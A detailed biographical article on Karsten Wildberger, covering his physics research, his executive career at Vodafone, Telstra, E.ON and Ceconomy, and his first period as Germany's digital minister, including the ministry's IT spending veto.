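# Karsten Wildberger: from telecom and retail executive to Germany's first digital minister

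## Physics, consulting and telecommunications, 1989 to 2016

Karsten Wildberger, born in Gießen on 5 September 1969, is a German physicist and business executive. Since 6 May 2025 he has served under Chancellor Friedrich Merz as Germany's Federal Minister for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation. He is the first to hold the office, because the ministry was created that day, and he joined Merz's party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), only that month. He spent the previous 27 years in business, first as a management consultant, then in mobile telephony in Britain, Germany, Romania and Australia, then on the board of the energy company E.ON, and from 2021 as head of Ceconomy, the listed holding company of the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn.

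The word "board", which comes up throughout Wildberger's career, means something different in Germany than in Britain or Australia. A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board (Vorstand) consists of the executives who run the company full time. The supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints and oversees them, and nobody may sit on both boards of one company at the same time. Shareholders elect the supervisory board, though in large companies the workforce fills up to half of the seats. IPP Journal's *E.ON and Uniper leadership teams complete* describes an example from late 2015. E.ON's supervisory board gave Wildberger a seat on the management board. He was to replace Bernhard Reutersberg, who asked the supervisory board to end his management contract because he was about to chair the supervisory board of Uniper, the company E.ON was spinning off. Australian and British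 companies normally have a single board of directors. Most of its members are "non-executive", meaning part-time outsiders who oversee the managers, and most senior managers have no seat on it.

### Physics at Aachen and Jülich

Wildberger left school in 1989 and studied physics at the Technical University of Munich and RWTH Aachen until 1995. He then spent two years on a doctorate at Aachen and the nearby Jülich Research Centre, according to the CV in the German government's *Karsten Wildberger is Federal Minister*. His supervisor was the theorist Peter Dederichs, whom he still described as "extraordinarily sharp" when RWTH's magazine, keep in touch, interviewed him in August 2025 for *I Always Believe in the Opportunities First*. His published CVs omit the title of his thesis, but in his papers from those years he calculated how electrons behave in thin layers and small clusters of metal.

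Layered metals were a natural subject at Jülich because Peter Grünberg had found there in 1988 that the electrical resistance of a stack of magnetic and non-magnetic films changes strongly in a magnetic field. Hard-disk makers later used this effect to read data. To calculate the properties of such a stack from first principles, a physicist has to know how an electron scatters off each atom and how the scattered wave then reaches all the other atoms. The Korringa-Kohn-Rostoker method, which dates from the 1940s and 1950s, uses one set of numbers for the scattering at a single atom and a separate set, the "structure constants", for the wave's travel between atoms.

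The structure constants cause the difficulty. In the standard version of the method, the wave travels far through the empty space between atoms, so every layer of the stack affects every other layer. For a stack of N layers, the equations fill a table of N rows and N columns with almost no zeros, and the work of solving them grows as N³.

In 1995, physicists described a way around this. The calculation can start from an imaginary crystal instead of empty space. Every atomic site in this crystal strongly repels electrons, so a wave of the relevant energy dies away exponentially within a few atomic distances. The physicist then corrects for the difference between the imaginary crystal and the real one. This method removes the long-range couplings and leaves the answer practically unchanged.

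Wildberger and his Jülich colleagues turned this into a working method for layers in a 1997 paper in *Physical Review B*. They calculated the short-range couplings atom by atom, then combined them into couplings between whole layers with a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which works because each layer repeats regularly in its own plane. They tested the method on slabs of copper. Because each layer now couples only to its near neighbours, most of the table consists of zeros and a computer can work through it layer by layer. The computing effort therefore grows in proportion to N. Going from 20 layers to 200 multiplies the work by ten, where cubic scaling would multiply it by a thousand. The group lost no accuracy that mattered in practice, provided that the calculation included the coupling to next-nearest neighbours and the imaginary crystal was repulsive enough.

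In 1995 Wildberger and colleagues also calculated that small clusters of ruthenium or rhodium on a silver surface would be magnetic, a prediction that experimenters could check. Neither metal is magnetic as an ordinary solid, but an atom with few neighbours generally keeps more of the magnetism it would have on its own.

Twelve years later, Honolka, Kuhnke and colleagues (2007) reported the test in *Absence of local magnetic moments in Ru and Rh impurities and clusters*. They deposited between about a fifth of an atomic layer and two full layers of ruthenium on silver, and smaller amounts of rhodium on silver and on platinum. They measured the ruthenium on silver at 5 kelvin in a magnetic field. A magnetic atom absorbs left-handed and right-handed circularly polarised X-rays to different degrees, so they shone both on the samples. These atoms showed no difference, which means any magnetic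 moment was below the detection limit of 0.04 Bohr magnetons per atom. An atom in ordinary iron has about 2.2. Honolka and colleagues noted that this contradicted the theoretical predictions. Their samples ranged from single atoms through clusters of various shapes to complete layers, so the choice of cluster is unlikely to explain the result.

The null result for rhodium counts against the 1995 prediction but not against the 1997 method, because the later paper is about how quickly a computer can solve a given set of equations. The prediction depended on the approximations theorists made in writing the equations down, and a null result does not show which of them was wrong.

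Wildberger left research, a decision he called difficult in the keep in touch interview. He had begun to doubt that the questions that fascinated him would last him a whole career, he found the work isolating outside a small circle of specialists, and he wanted to work with people. He moved into consulting, which offered many subjects in a short time, and became interested in telecommunications there.

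### Consulting, T-Mobile and Vodafone

From 1998 to 2003 Wildberger was a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group in Düsseldorf. He advised energy and telecommunications companies, according to *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, a biography on the website of the Aachen Engineering Award, on whose advisory board he sat. He completed an MBA in 2000 at INSEAD, the business school in Fontainebleau, near Paris.

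In 2003 he moved to T-Mobile, the mobile arm of Deutsche Telekom, first in London and then in Bonn. According to a biography published by the Australian operator Telstra when it later hired him, he was Head of Sales Channel Finance and Head of Channel Management in Britain, then Executive Vice President for Channel Management in Germany. A sales channel is a route by which a phone company reaches its customers, such as its own shops, independent dealers or a website. T-Mobile Germany then had 29 million customers and revenue of about €8 billion. By October 2015 Telstra was describing his T-Mobile jobs as "Executive Vice President roles in Finance, Sales and Marketing" in both countries, although its earlier biography gave that rank only to the German post and listed no marketing job.

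Vodafone hired him in 2006 as chief financial officer of its Romanian subsidiary and promoted him in 2008 to chief commercial officer for consumers. In that job he ran the shops and other retail channels, handset logistics, marketing of residential offers, and customer service. Ziarul Financiar, a Bucharest business daily that interviewed him in 2009, ranked him number two in the company's management.

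Romania's mobile market was weak at the time. Revenue growth at the two largest operators, Orange and Vodafone, had dropped from more than 30% in 2005 to about 1% at the end of 2008, and the Romanian leu had lost about 14% against the euro within a year. Wildberger told Ziarul Financiar that he saw no prospect of higher revenue and that "the key is profitability now". The results for the year to March 2010 roughly fit that description. Total revenue fell by 21%, to €921.5 million, while the company's chief executive said in Revista Cariere's *Liliana Solomon, CEO Vodafone Romania* that its operating margin (before interest, tax and depreciation) fell by only 3%. These results reveal little about Wildberger personally, because the recession and price regulation hit every operator, and a weaker leu shrinks revenue in euros even if customers pay as much as before. They do show that his first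 large commercial job was defending margins in a shrinking market.

Telstra also said he had been interim chief executive of Vodafone Romania, but gave no dates. Solomon had been with the Romanian company for five years when she handed over to Inaki Berroeta on 1 December 2010, and Business Review, a Bucharest magazine, reported that her new job in London began the same day. Wildberger may have stood in for one of them during an absence, but a longer period in sole charge looks unlikely.

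Wildberger's official CVs place him on a Vodafone board in both Romania and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2011, but reports from the time place him in Romania for nearly all of that period. Otilia Haraga, writing in the same magazine in 2011, reported that he would leave the Romanian company on 1 August to take up "a new role within the Vodafone Group". Romania Insider's *Mihai Ghyka, former Bergenbier CEO, moves to Vodafone Romania to lead consumer* (2011) gives the same account, and neither article names the role. It could well have been in England, where Vodafone has its headquarters. But he was back at the Boston Consulting Group before the end of 2011, so the role could have lasted five months at most, and the biography that Telstra published in 2012 lists no British post at Vodafone. The only British jobs for which there is a title are his two at T-Mobile.

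Wildberger worked at the Boston Consulting Group again from 2011 to 2012, this time in a more senior role as a partner and managing director in Germany. He was a core member of the firm's telecoms, media and technology practice and advised telecommunications companies, utilities and industrial goods manufacturers.

### Telstra

Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, announced Wildberger's appointment in November 2012. He started in Melbourne on 2 January 2013 as Group Managing Director, Consumer. He reported to Gordon Ballantyne, the Chief Customer Officer, rather than to the chief executive.

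In May 2015, the month Andrew Penn succeeded David Thodey as chief executive, Wildberger also took on products, at first in an acting capacity. Several senior people left over the following half year, including Ballantyne, who announced his departure on 7 October. Two days later Penn made Wildberger Group Executive Retail, his first role at Telstra reporting directly to the chief executive. Foye (2015), in *Telstra replaces retail boss*, put the size of the portfolio at 18 billion Australian dollars. It covered consumer and business customers, products and the digital unit. Foye's report also lists media and marketing, but Telstra gave those to another executive, Joe Pollard, in the same announcement.

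He resigned eight weeks later, on 4 December. Telstra (2015) cited personal reasons and said he planned to return to Germany for an executive job outside telecommunications, which was the seat at E.ON. Penn called him "a great executive" and said he was sorry to lose him. SBS News's *Telstra looks for a retail boss yet again* noted that the company now needed its third head of retail in three months. Wildberger stayed until 31 March 2016. Telstra had by then hired Kevin Russell, a former head of the consumer business at its rival Optus, but he could not start until late April, so the company needed temporary arrangements for the weeks in between.

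It is hard to tell how much of Telstra's success in these years was due to Wildberger. The company launched two well-known products in 2015: Telstra Air, a national network of Wi-Fi hotspots, and Telstra TV, a streaming service for the television set. Both launches fell within his area, since he was responsible for consumers throughout and for products from May of that year. He can fairly be credited with bringing them to market, but saying he created them would go too far. A national Wi-Fi network takes longer to plan and build than the few months he had been in charge of products, and Telstra's announcements about him do not link him to either idea.

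The growth figures are mostly credited to Ballantyne. Foye reported Telstra's estimate that he had added more than 2 billion dollars in revenue over his five years, and SBS News linked him to the return of five million customers and to a retail division that brought in 65% of the company's revenue in 2014/15. Wildberger ran the consumer side of that division for well over half of those five years. He must have contributed to the result, but there are no separate figures for his part of the business. He held the top retail job for eight weeks before resigning and for less than four months of notice, which is too short a time to judge his performance in it.

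Later biographies, including the Aachen biography and Trends Festival's *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, which dates from his years at E.ON, describe him as in charge of Telstra's digital transformation from the beginning. Telstra's own announcements first list a digital unit among his duties in October 2015. Both can be true, since the head of a consumer business is usually involved with its website and apps. But his documented responsibility for a digital business unit lasted less than six months.

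### What the official CVs make of these years

Three German institutions publish short CVs of the minister in English: the digital ministry (BMDS), in *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*; the federal government; and the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the country's main industry association, in *Karsten Wildberger*. The CVs list the same employers but differ on what he did there.

| Source | Vodafone, 2006–2011 | Telstra |
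|---|---|---|
| BMDS | Member of the Board of Directors, "for Romania and the UK" | "Non-executive Director", 2012–2016 |
| German Federal Government | Member of the Board in Romania and Great Britain | Member of the Board, 2012–2016 |
| BDI | Member of the Executive Board, Romania and the United Kingdom | Member of the Board, 2012–2016 |
| Company announcements and press reports of the time | Finance chief, then consumer chief, in Romania; an unnamed group role from August 2011 | Full-time executive, 2 January 2013 to 31 March 2016; directorships at Telstra Foundation and Telstra Ventures |

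The ministry's description, "Non-executive Director", is the worst of these, because Telstra's non-executive directors were outsiders who oversaw its managers, and Wildberger was one of the managers. He also held directorships at the group's charitable foundation and its investment arm, which somebody may have confused with a seat on the main board.

"Member of the Board" is easier to explain. Germans often use *Vorstand* for the top executives of any company, including foreign ones that have no such body, and the word is then translated into English as "board". Even in this loose sense, the title fits only the last six months, because he worked one level lower, under Ballantyne, for the 33 months before that. The loose sense fits better at Vodafone, where he was part of the Romanian subsidiary's management, although a reader who sees "Board of Directors, Vodafone" will think of the parent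 company in England.

The starting year of 2012 probably comes from the hiring announcement. Converge Digest's *Telstra Hires Ex Vodafone Exec* (2012) reported it on 15 November, about seven weeks before Wildberger began work.

These discrepancies seem more likely to come from careless translation than from a wish to impress. BDI also understates his 1995 degree by listing it as a bachelor's. The normal physics degree in Germany at that time was the Diplom, roughly a master's, and Telstra listed a master's in 2012. The ministry's version understates his work in Australia. Read literally, it implies that he spent those years attending board meetings, when he was running the consumer business of the country's largest phone company.

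## E.ON and MediaMarktSaturn, 2016 to 2025

Wildberger joined the management board of E.ON in April 2016, directly after Telstra. E.ON had just moved its conventional power stations and global energy trading into Uniper. It kept its wind and solar farms, its local electricity and gas networks, and "customer solutions", which mostly means selling energy to households and firms.

IPP Journal reported in late 2015 that Wildberger would be E.ON's Chief Markets Officer, in charge of innovation, product development and renewables. By early 2017 he was Chief Operating Officer Commercial, and his colleague Leonhard Birnbaum was responsible for renewables. E.ON's *Facts & Figures 2017* (2017) lists Wildberger's duties as retail and customer solutions, small-scale local power generation, energy management, marketing, innovation, digital transformation and IT. These duties were much closer than renewables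 to his earlier work at Vodafone and Telstra.

The retail business had more than 22 million customers, including 7.0 million in Britain and 6.1 million in Germany. It earned about €0.8 billion of the group's €3.1 billion adjusted operating profit in 2016, roughly half of what the networks earned. Regulators largely set what a network may charge, so its income is steady, whereas an energy retailer sells much the same product as its competitors and can lose customers at any time. Selling additional services is one way to reduce this risk, but only 400,000 of E.ON's customers bought any. In 2019 the company took over most of its rival innogy, and Wildberger's area grew to about 50 million customers in 15 countries.

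### E.ON Home

E.ON Home was an attempt to sell such a service. A house with solar panels, a battery, an electric car and a heat pump usually had a separate app for each device, and the apps did not work together. In September 2018 E.ON and Microsoft announced a single app for all these devices. Clean Energy Wire's *E.ON partners with Microsoft to offer smart home energy services* (2018), a digest of a Handelsblatt report, explains that Microsoft had the cloud and chip technology, while E.ON had the customers and wanted profitable services to add to its basic power supply.

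The savings come mainly from timing. In 2019 a German household paid about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity from the grid and received about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity fed in from a new rooftop system. A household that charges its car at noon from its own panels, rather than in the evening from the grid, saves about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour. Software that monitors the state of every device can make that choice automatically.

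According to Energynomics' *E.ON develops highly-secure smart and efficient connected home solution* (2018), the announced product would also learn when residents usually came home and heat the rooms in advance. It would sell surplus electricity from the panels or the car battery when market prices were high, and detect when cheap renewable power was available from the grid. A box in each home would store the household's data in encrypted form. Microsoft's Azure Sphere system protected the box with a certified chip, its own operating system and a cloud service that supplied security updates.

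E.ON showed the product at the E-world trade fair in Essen in February 2019. Visitors could watch live data from a show house in London on solar output, car battery charge and power drawn from the grid. Energy Industry Review's *E.ON presents world’s first for intelligent energy control at home*, which reprints the company's press release, describes a "digital cockpit" that controls the devices and optimises them with algorithms. The article does not mention selling electricity on the market, the most ambitious of the features announced five months earlier.

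This was a small commercial venture for E.ON. The company cited a study forecasting that European sales of smart home systems would grow from 40,000 a year to 200,000 within three years. Even a fifth of that larger market would have been only 40,000 homes a year, and E.ON had more than 22 million customers. E.ON later reported that the number of installed home energy devices grew from 100,000 to 125,000 during 2021, but that count covers hardware such as solar panels and batteries and is a poor measure of how many people used the app.

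The E.ON Home name has lasted, though at least part of the technology has changed. gridX's *E.ON Energie Deutschland* describes how E.ON's German retail company chose gridX, a German energy software firm, to support its home energy management product. In April 2026 E.ON offered independent installers an "E.ON Home Energiemanager", according to the slides in pv magazine's *So können unabhängige Installateure Energiemanagement anbieten* (2026). It works with any electricity tariff and with devices from different manufacturers. So the idea of one control system for the whole house was sound, but no published figures show that E.ON Home was a commercial success during Wildberger's years at the company.

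### A paper on making AI intelligible

While E.ON was bringing this product to market, Wildberger briefly returned to academic publishing. He wrote *A fuzzy linguistic supported framework to increase Artificial Intelligence intelligibility* (2019) with Juan Bernabé-Moreno, who worked both at E.ON and in the computer science and AI department of the University of Granada. The eight-page paper addressed a practical obstacle to using machine learning in companies, and they presented it at a conference on information technology and quantitative management.

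The obstacle is a communication gap between experts and models. Experts in a subject often cannot interpret a model's output, even with methods designed to explain it, and the model cannot learn much of what the experts know because it is missing from the data. Bernabé-Moreno and Wildberger proposed narrowing the gap with fuzzy linguistic modelling, a way of calculating with words such as "low", "medium" and "high".

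Fuzzy logic lets a number count as "high" to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary logic allows only yes or no. Suppose an energy retailer's model estimates a 65% probability that a customer will leave within a year. The company's sales experts have agreed that a 50% risk is fully "medium" and a 70% risk is fully "high", with a linear change from one to the other in between. A 65% risk is then high to a degree of (65 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.75 and medium to a degree of 0.25. The sales team sees "fairly high risk" instead of a decimal.

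Experts can also use the same vocabulary to give knowledge to the computer. An expert might say that customers with a high bill and a recent complaint are likely to leave. If a customer's bill is high to degree 0.6 and the complaint is recent to degree 0.9, the rule applies to degree 0.6 under the common convention of taking the lower value. The computer can then combine the expert's rule with the model's estimate.

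The technique requires someone to decide where "medium" ends and "high" begins, and experts may disagree. Turning a number into a word also loses precision. Most importantly, the word describes the model's answer without explaining how the model reached it. If an estimate of 65% is wrong, "fairly high" is equally wrong, and it may look more trustworthy because it is easier to read.

Wildberger was the second of two authors, and fuzzy modelling was much closer to Bernabé-Moreno's academic work than to his own, so this paper alone hardly makes him an AI researcher. But it does show that he was thinking about how specialists use machine learning several years before chatbots made AI a common topic among chief executives.

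### E.ON Next

His largest task at E.ON was in Britain. E.ON had acquired npower, a loss-making supplier, along with innogy. The ICON's *E.ON allies with Octopus Energy in a UK retail business overhaul* reports that npower lost 590,000 customers in 2019 alone. New competitors were undercutting the old suppliers, and a regulatory cap limited the prices both could charge. A company in that position has to reduce its "cost to serve", which is what it spends per customer on billing, customer service and administration.

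In November 2019 E.ON decided to move npower's household and small-business customers onto an E.ON computer platform and to close or shrink much of the rest of npower. It kept looking for a better platform, and on 23 March 2020 it announced that it had chosen Kraken, the software of its competitor Octopus Energy. E.ON UK (2020) said the platform had to allow a fast migration at a competitive cost and without interrupting service.

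E.ON kept its customers and founded a wholly owned subsidiary, E.ON Next, to serve them. E.ON Next ran its own copy of Kraken and developed it further with Octopus's software company. Kraken brings customer data, billing and service into one system and automates much of the routine work. E.ON Next also gave each customer a fixed team of advisers. Because the company was new, E.ON could set up these working methods from scratch and move customers in gradually, first npower's and then its own. Wildberger said the new company would be a "long-term cost leader".

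The migration began in July 2020, slightly later than planned, and finished in early May 2021. E.ON said it had moved more than two million npower customers and still had 3.5 million of its own to move. Utility Week (2021) reported 2.9 million npower customers. The figures may differ because a household that buys both electricity and gas could be counted once or twice.

The financial results also came early. E.ON had set a target of at least £100 million in British operating profit for 2022, according to NS Energy's *E.ON and Kraken Technologies form strategic partnership*. Euronews (2021) reported that the British retail business earned €84 million in the first quarter of 2021, after a loss of €2 million a year before. E.ON then said it expected to pass £100 million that year. Energy retailers tend to earn more in winter because people heat their homes, but a change of €86 million is still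 large.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to Kraken. Current±'s *E.ON off to successful start as its profits soar in Q1 2021* (2021) links the npower takeover to 4,500 job losses. E.ON had decided on the cuts at npower before it signed the Kraken agreement, so it would have made many of those savings on another platform too. E.ON forecast that, compared with the plan of November 2019, the software would add more than £50 million to operating profit in 2023 and more than £100 million a year after that. Most of this benefit was due after Wildberger had left.

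In the first half of 2021, operating profit in the whole retail division rose by 75% to €838 million. E.ON (2021) named cooler weather as a main reason, along with better operations and the British savings. For the full year, E.ON (2022) reported that the division's profit before interest, tax and depreciation rose by 45% to €1.5 billion. But British sales fell in the first quarter of 2021 because the company had fewer customers and charged lower prices. Wildberger's British turnaround was therefore mainly a cost-cutting success. He was the board member responsible, while Michael Lewis, the head of E.ON UK, ran the business day to day.

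### Ceconomy and the Kellerhals family

Wildberger left E.ON at his own request in the summer of 2021. Energynomics reported that Patrick Lammers, the head of E.ON's Dutch subsidiary Essent, would succeed him. On 1 August Wildberger became chief executive of Ceconomy, which had been under an interim chief since October 2019. He also took over its operating company, MediaMarktSaturn, from Ferran Reverter, who was moving to FC Barcelona, according to W&V's *Eon-Manager Wildberger führt Media-Saturn-Holding*.

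The separation was partly a legacy of one of the longest ownership disputes in German retailing. Erich Kellerhals had founded MediaMarkt in Munich in 1979 with his wife Helga and two partners. The founders later sold a majority, which ended up with the retail group Metro, but the Kellerhals family kept about 22%. This gave the family a veto, because important decisions at the shareholders' meeting needed 80% of the votes and Metro had only 78%. In 2011 Metro set up an advisory board that could decide by simple majority. Kellerhals spent years fighting in court over this board and over who controlled the company and its managers. Ceconomy inherited Metro's stake and the dispute when Metro split in 2017. Kellerhals died at the end of that year.

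The two sides reached a settlement in December 2020, more than seven months before Wildberger arrived. The family's investment company, Convergenta, would give up its stake in MediaMarktSaturn, which the parties valued at about €815 million, and with it the family's veto over the subsidiary. In return it would receive €130 million in cash, bonds convertible into shares, and enough new shares in the parent company, Ceconomy, to become the largest shareholder. Convergenta's stake in Ceconomy could rise to 29.9%, just below the 30% at which German law requires an investor to bid for the whole company.

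Ceconomy and MediaMarktSaturn had also begun to share management before Wildberger arrived. HRNxt's *Karsten Wildberger to take charge as Ceconomy’s CEO* (2021) notes that Florian Wieser, MediaMarktSaturn's finance chief, had already taken on the same job at Ceconomy in April. Wildberger's predecessors negotiated the deal, but he deserves credit for completing it. Some shareholders had challenged the vote that approved it, so Ceconomy held a second vote in April 2022 and closed the transaction that June.

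### The ransomware attack

Wildberger was three months into the job when criminals using the Hive ransomware encrypted servers at MediaMarktSaturn during the night of 7 to 8 November 2021. Ransomware makes a company's files unreadable so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The technology news site BleepingComputer reported that the attackers first demanded 240 million dollars, apparently as an opening bid.

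The attack came less than three weeks before Black Friday. The shops stayed open and the online shops kept working, but affected stores had trouble handling card payments, returns and pickups of online orders. MediaMarktSaturn confirmed the attack, informed the authorities and began repairing its systems. It did not disclose whether it paid a ransom. Its response looks competent from outside, since it kept selling through its most important season, but it is impossible to judge properly without knowing whether the company paid and how much the repairs cost in full.

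### The 2022 strategy and its results

In May 2022 Wildberger presented a new strategy to run MediaMarktSaturn's shops and online business as one. The company had long treated them somewhat as rivals. Customers could order online and collect in a shop an hour later, or get advice in a shop and have the product delivered. The shops would also serve as small warehouses, which purely online competitors do not have.

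The second part of the strategy was to earn money beyond selling electronics from its own stock, which brought very thin margins. The company expanded its online marketplace, where other sellers pay a commission on their sales. It also sold advertising space to manufacturers on its websites and in its shops, and promoted services such as repairs, insurance, installation and financing. None of this adds much to sales, so operating profit is a better test of the strategy. When another seller sells a €500 washing machine through the marketplace, for example, MediaMarkt books only its commission, rather than the €500 it would book for selling the machine itself.

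Ceconomy's financial year ends on 30 September, so Wildberger was responsible for only the last two months of 2020/21. The figures are rounded, and the operating profit leaves out one-off items.

| Financial year | Sales | Online share of sales | Adjusted operating profit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | €21.4 billion | about a third | €237 million | about €230 million |
| 2021/22 | €21.8 billion | about a quarter | €208 million | about €130 million |
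| 2022/23 | €22.2 billion | just under a quarter | €243 million | about −€40 million |
| 2023/24 | €22.4 billion | just under a quarter | €305 million | about €75 million |

The end of the pandemic explains most of the fall in the online share, which might otherwise look like a failure for a manager with a digital reputation. Governments had closed many of the shops in the winter of 2020/21, so customers had to order online. When the shops reopened, people went back to them.

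Sales grew by only 5% in three years, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by about 17%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the company because electronics prices did not rise as much, and Ceconomy sold its Swedish and Portuguese businesses in 2023. However, very high inflation in Turkey, where MediaMarkt is also a large retailer, increased the sales figures. Overall, there is little sign of strong underlying growth.

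Operating profit is the more convincing part of the record. It fell in Wildberger's first full year, as the war in Ukraine and rising energy bills made consumers cautious, and then rose by almost half in two years. Inflation cannot easily explain the rise, because it also increased the company's wages, rents and electricity costs. The new sources of income and cost control probably contributed. But profit rose from a low base, and even in 2023/24 Ceconomy made only about €1.40 of operating profit per €100 of sales. The net loss of 2022/23 came largely from one-off charges, including the cost of leaving Sweden.

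Ceconomy's share price fell from a little over €4 when Wildberger started to below €2 in the autumn of 2022, then recovered to a little over €3 by the time he left. The company's market value was about €1.5 billion both when he started and when he left, because it had increased its number of shares by a third in the meantime. It issued the new shares to the Kellerhals family in exchange for the 22% of MediaMarktSaturn it did not already own.

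### JD.com's bid

Wildberger gave up both posts on 5 May 2025, the day before he became a minister. On 24 July Ceconomy confirmed it was in advanced talks with JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers. On 30 July JD.com announced an offer of €4.60 a share, or about €2.2 billion for the whole company. The Kellerhals family agreed to sell a small part of its holding and keep about 25%. When the offer closed in November, JD.com had secured about 60% of the shares, which together with the family's stake made roughly 85%.

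JD.com's offer came twelve weeks after he left, so his successors agreed its terms. But large takeovers usually take months to prepare, and the first contacts may have taken place while he was still there. The offer was about 40% above the average share price of the preceding three months and slightly above the share price when he started. JD.com evidently valued the company more highly than the stock market did. Some of that value may have come from his work on stores and logistics, though a Chinese retailer seeking a way into Europe would also have paid for the 1,000 or so shops that MediaMarktSaturn had before he came.

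## The new ministry and its record, April 2025 to December 2026

### Merz's surprise choice

Friedrich Merz named Wildberger as his digital minister on 28 April 2025, eight days before the new government took office. Hardly anyone in Berlin had expected it. Other names had circulated for the post, and heise online's *Government formation* noted that Wildberger had said little in public about politics. Lena-Sophie Müller, the head of Initiative D21, a network of companies and public bodies concerned with digital society, told the broadcaster DW that she had called several contacts to ask about him and "nobody really knew him". He had never held political office, had no seat in parliament, and belonged to no party until he joined the CDU in May, at about the time he became a minister.

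Germany had ministers with "digital" in their title from 2013, when Alexander Dobrindt became Minister of Transport and Digital Infrastructure. In the outgoing government, Volker Wissing was Minister for Digital and Transport. These ministers were responsible for broadband and mobile networks as well as motorways and railways, while the interior ministry was responsible for putting public services online. The CDU had campaigned for a separate digital ministry (Kroet, 2025, *Germany’s Merz appoints MediaMarkt chief as new digital minister*). Wildberger is the first digital minister in the sense that he is the first who is not also responsible for transport.

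Although Wildberger joined the CDU late, he already had ties to the circles around it. He had held a role since 2017 in the Economic Council of the CDU, a business association close to the party but formally separate from it. The English text on heise online calls him an "honorary member", which is probably a translation of *ehrenamtlich*, a German word that describes unpaid voluntary work. Merz was a vice-president of the association from 2019 to 2021, so the two men could easily have met there.

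Commentators compared Wildberger, a business outsider expected to make the state more efficient, with Elon Musk, who was then leading cuts to the US government. Niklas Potrafke, an economist at the ifo institute in Munich, told DW that the two might share a taste for "disruption", by which he meant rethinking administrative procedures from scratch. The similarity largely ends there. Musk pushed for mass dismissals from outside the regular government, while Wildberger promised "friendly tenacity" and joined a cabinet in which he needs his colleagues' agreement for most things.

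Potrafke also warned that executives appointed as ministers might write rules that favour their own industry, knowing that they will return to it. DW mentions EU data protection and AI law as safeguards, but those laws govern how organisations use data and AI, and do little about a minister's private interests. The German constitution is more relevant because it forbids ministers to hold another paid job or help manage a company. Wildberger had left Ceconomy the day before he took office. Former ministers must also report any job they plan to take within 18 months of leaving, and the government can block it, normally for up to a year. The rules are weakest on shares. Members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, must publish large shareholdings, but Wildberger was not a member, and the law did not require ministers as such to publish theirs when he took office.

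Merz moved several responsibilities to the new ministry, including "investment reviews", which appeared in a list of tasks concerning the digital economy. Less than three months later, JD.com bid for Ceconomy, Wildberger's old company. Because the government can review takeovers by buyers from outside the EU, the bid created a possible conflict of interest. There is no evidence in this formal overlap that Wildberger influenced the sale, but clear disclosure rules would be useful in such cases.

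### The decree of 6 May 2025

Merz created the ministry with an organisational decree that took effect the day he signed it. DW reports that five ministries and the Chancellery had to give up responsibilities, and the official text, *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), supports this count. *Merz's government decree gives German digital ministry extensive powers* (Kroet, 2025) counts six ministries.

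| Previously responsible | Main tasks that moved to the digital ministry |
|---|---|
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy, strategic foresight, behavioural research |
| Interior ministry | Digital administration, federal IT and networks, cybersecurity of the federal administration, general IT purchasing |
| Transport ministry | Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure such as broadband |
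| Economics ministry | Cutting bureaucracy, digital economy, law on the use of data |
| Finance ministry | The federal IT service centre except its tax work, the "sovereign cloud" |
| Justice ministry | Offices for better lawmaking, the lead in applying the AI Act |

The industry association Bitkom welcomed the change, stressing that digital policy now had its own ministry with its own budget (Bitkom, 2025). Dirk Freytag, president of the BVDW, another association, also welcomed it but said in a statement that data policy "remains fragmented".

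The text has other gaps. The interior ministry kept passports, identity cards and identity management, and the research ministry received SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. Wildberger's best-known project, the digital wallet, therefore depended on areas run by both ministries, because the first document in the wallet is the identity card and a company founded by SPRIND is developing the wallet.

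The first open struggle was over ITZBund, the federal IT service centre, which runs computers and software for much of the federal administration. A minister who wants to standardise federal IT would like to control it. Because the constitution reserves tax administration for the finance authorities, Merz left the centre's tax work with the finance ministry, which was to set up a new IT provider for it. The rest was supposed to go to Wildberger.

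Lars Klingbeil, the finance minister and leader of the Social Democrats, resisted. He was more powerful than Wildberger, who could not make him hand over what the decree promised. In July 2025 the federal audit office found that the government had still not settled in detail how the digital, interior and finance ministries would apply the decree (Bundesrechnungshof, 2025). The office's later review of the new ministry's 2026 budget described the transfer of part of the centre as still to come. heise online's *Missing Link*, an assessment of the ministry's first year, reports that the two ministers eventually reached an agreement. It calls the episode a "crash course in political power practice" and treats the outcome as a defeat for Wildberger, but does not give the terms.

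### The IT spending veto

Merz also gave the ministry a veto over all "significant" IT spending by federal ministries and the authorities under them. Previously, only the finance ministry could block other ministries' spending in this way.

The decree left the details to an agreement, which the Chancellery, the digital ministry and the finance ministry concluded at the end of 2025. A project counts as significant if it costs more than €500,000 in one budget year or €3 million in total. A project costing €400,000 a year for five years, for example, stays below both limits, but over eight years it would cost €3.2 million and need approval. Smaller projects need approval too if they serve a strategic purpose such as cybersecurity. The ministry explained the procedure to other departments in BMDS's *Überblick Zustimmungsvorbehalt für alle wesentlichen IT-Ausgaben der unmittelbaren Bundesverwaltung*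 (2025):

1. A ministry enters its IT plans in a shared database. It can ask for an informal check at any time of year.
2. It submits projects that need approval at least 28 days before its budget estimates are due.
3. The digital ministry examines them, concentrating on areas where ministries often duplicate each other's work, such as data centres and cloud services. It can attach conditions to its approval.
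4. The ministry confirms to the finance ministry in writing that it has this approval. Without the confirmation, the finance ministry leaves the project out of the budget.
5. Any conditions still apply when the ministry buys the technology and carries out the project.

The veto is enforceable because the finance ministry takes part in the fourth step. Otherwise, a ministry could ignore a refusal and put the project in its budget anyway.

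The veto does not cover the defence ministry, police and security work, the foreign intelligence service or the tax administration, and some of these spend heavily on IT. The digital ministry also cannot spend the money it blocks, so if it refuses a ministry's plan for a new document system, it cannot order a better one on that ministry's behalf. Under the constitution each minister runs his or her own department, and heise online's *Approval Requirement* explains that the coalition limited the digital ministry to a veto to respect this principle. The federal audit office had wanted a permanent central IT budget, and Stefan Heumann of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation said such a budget would have gone much further than the veto.

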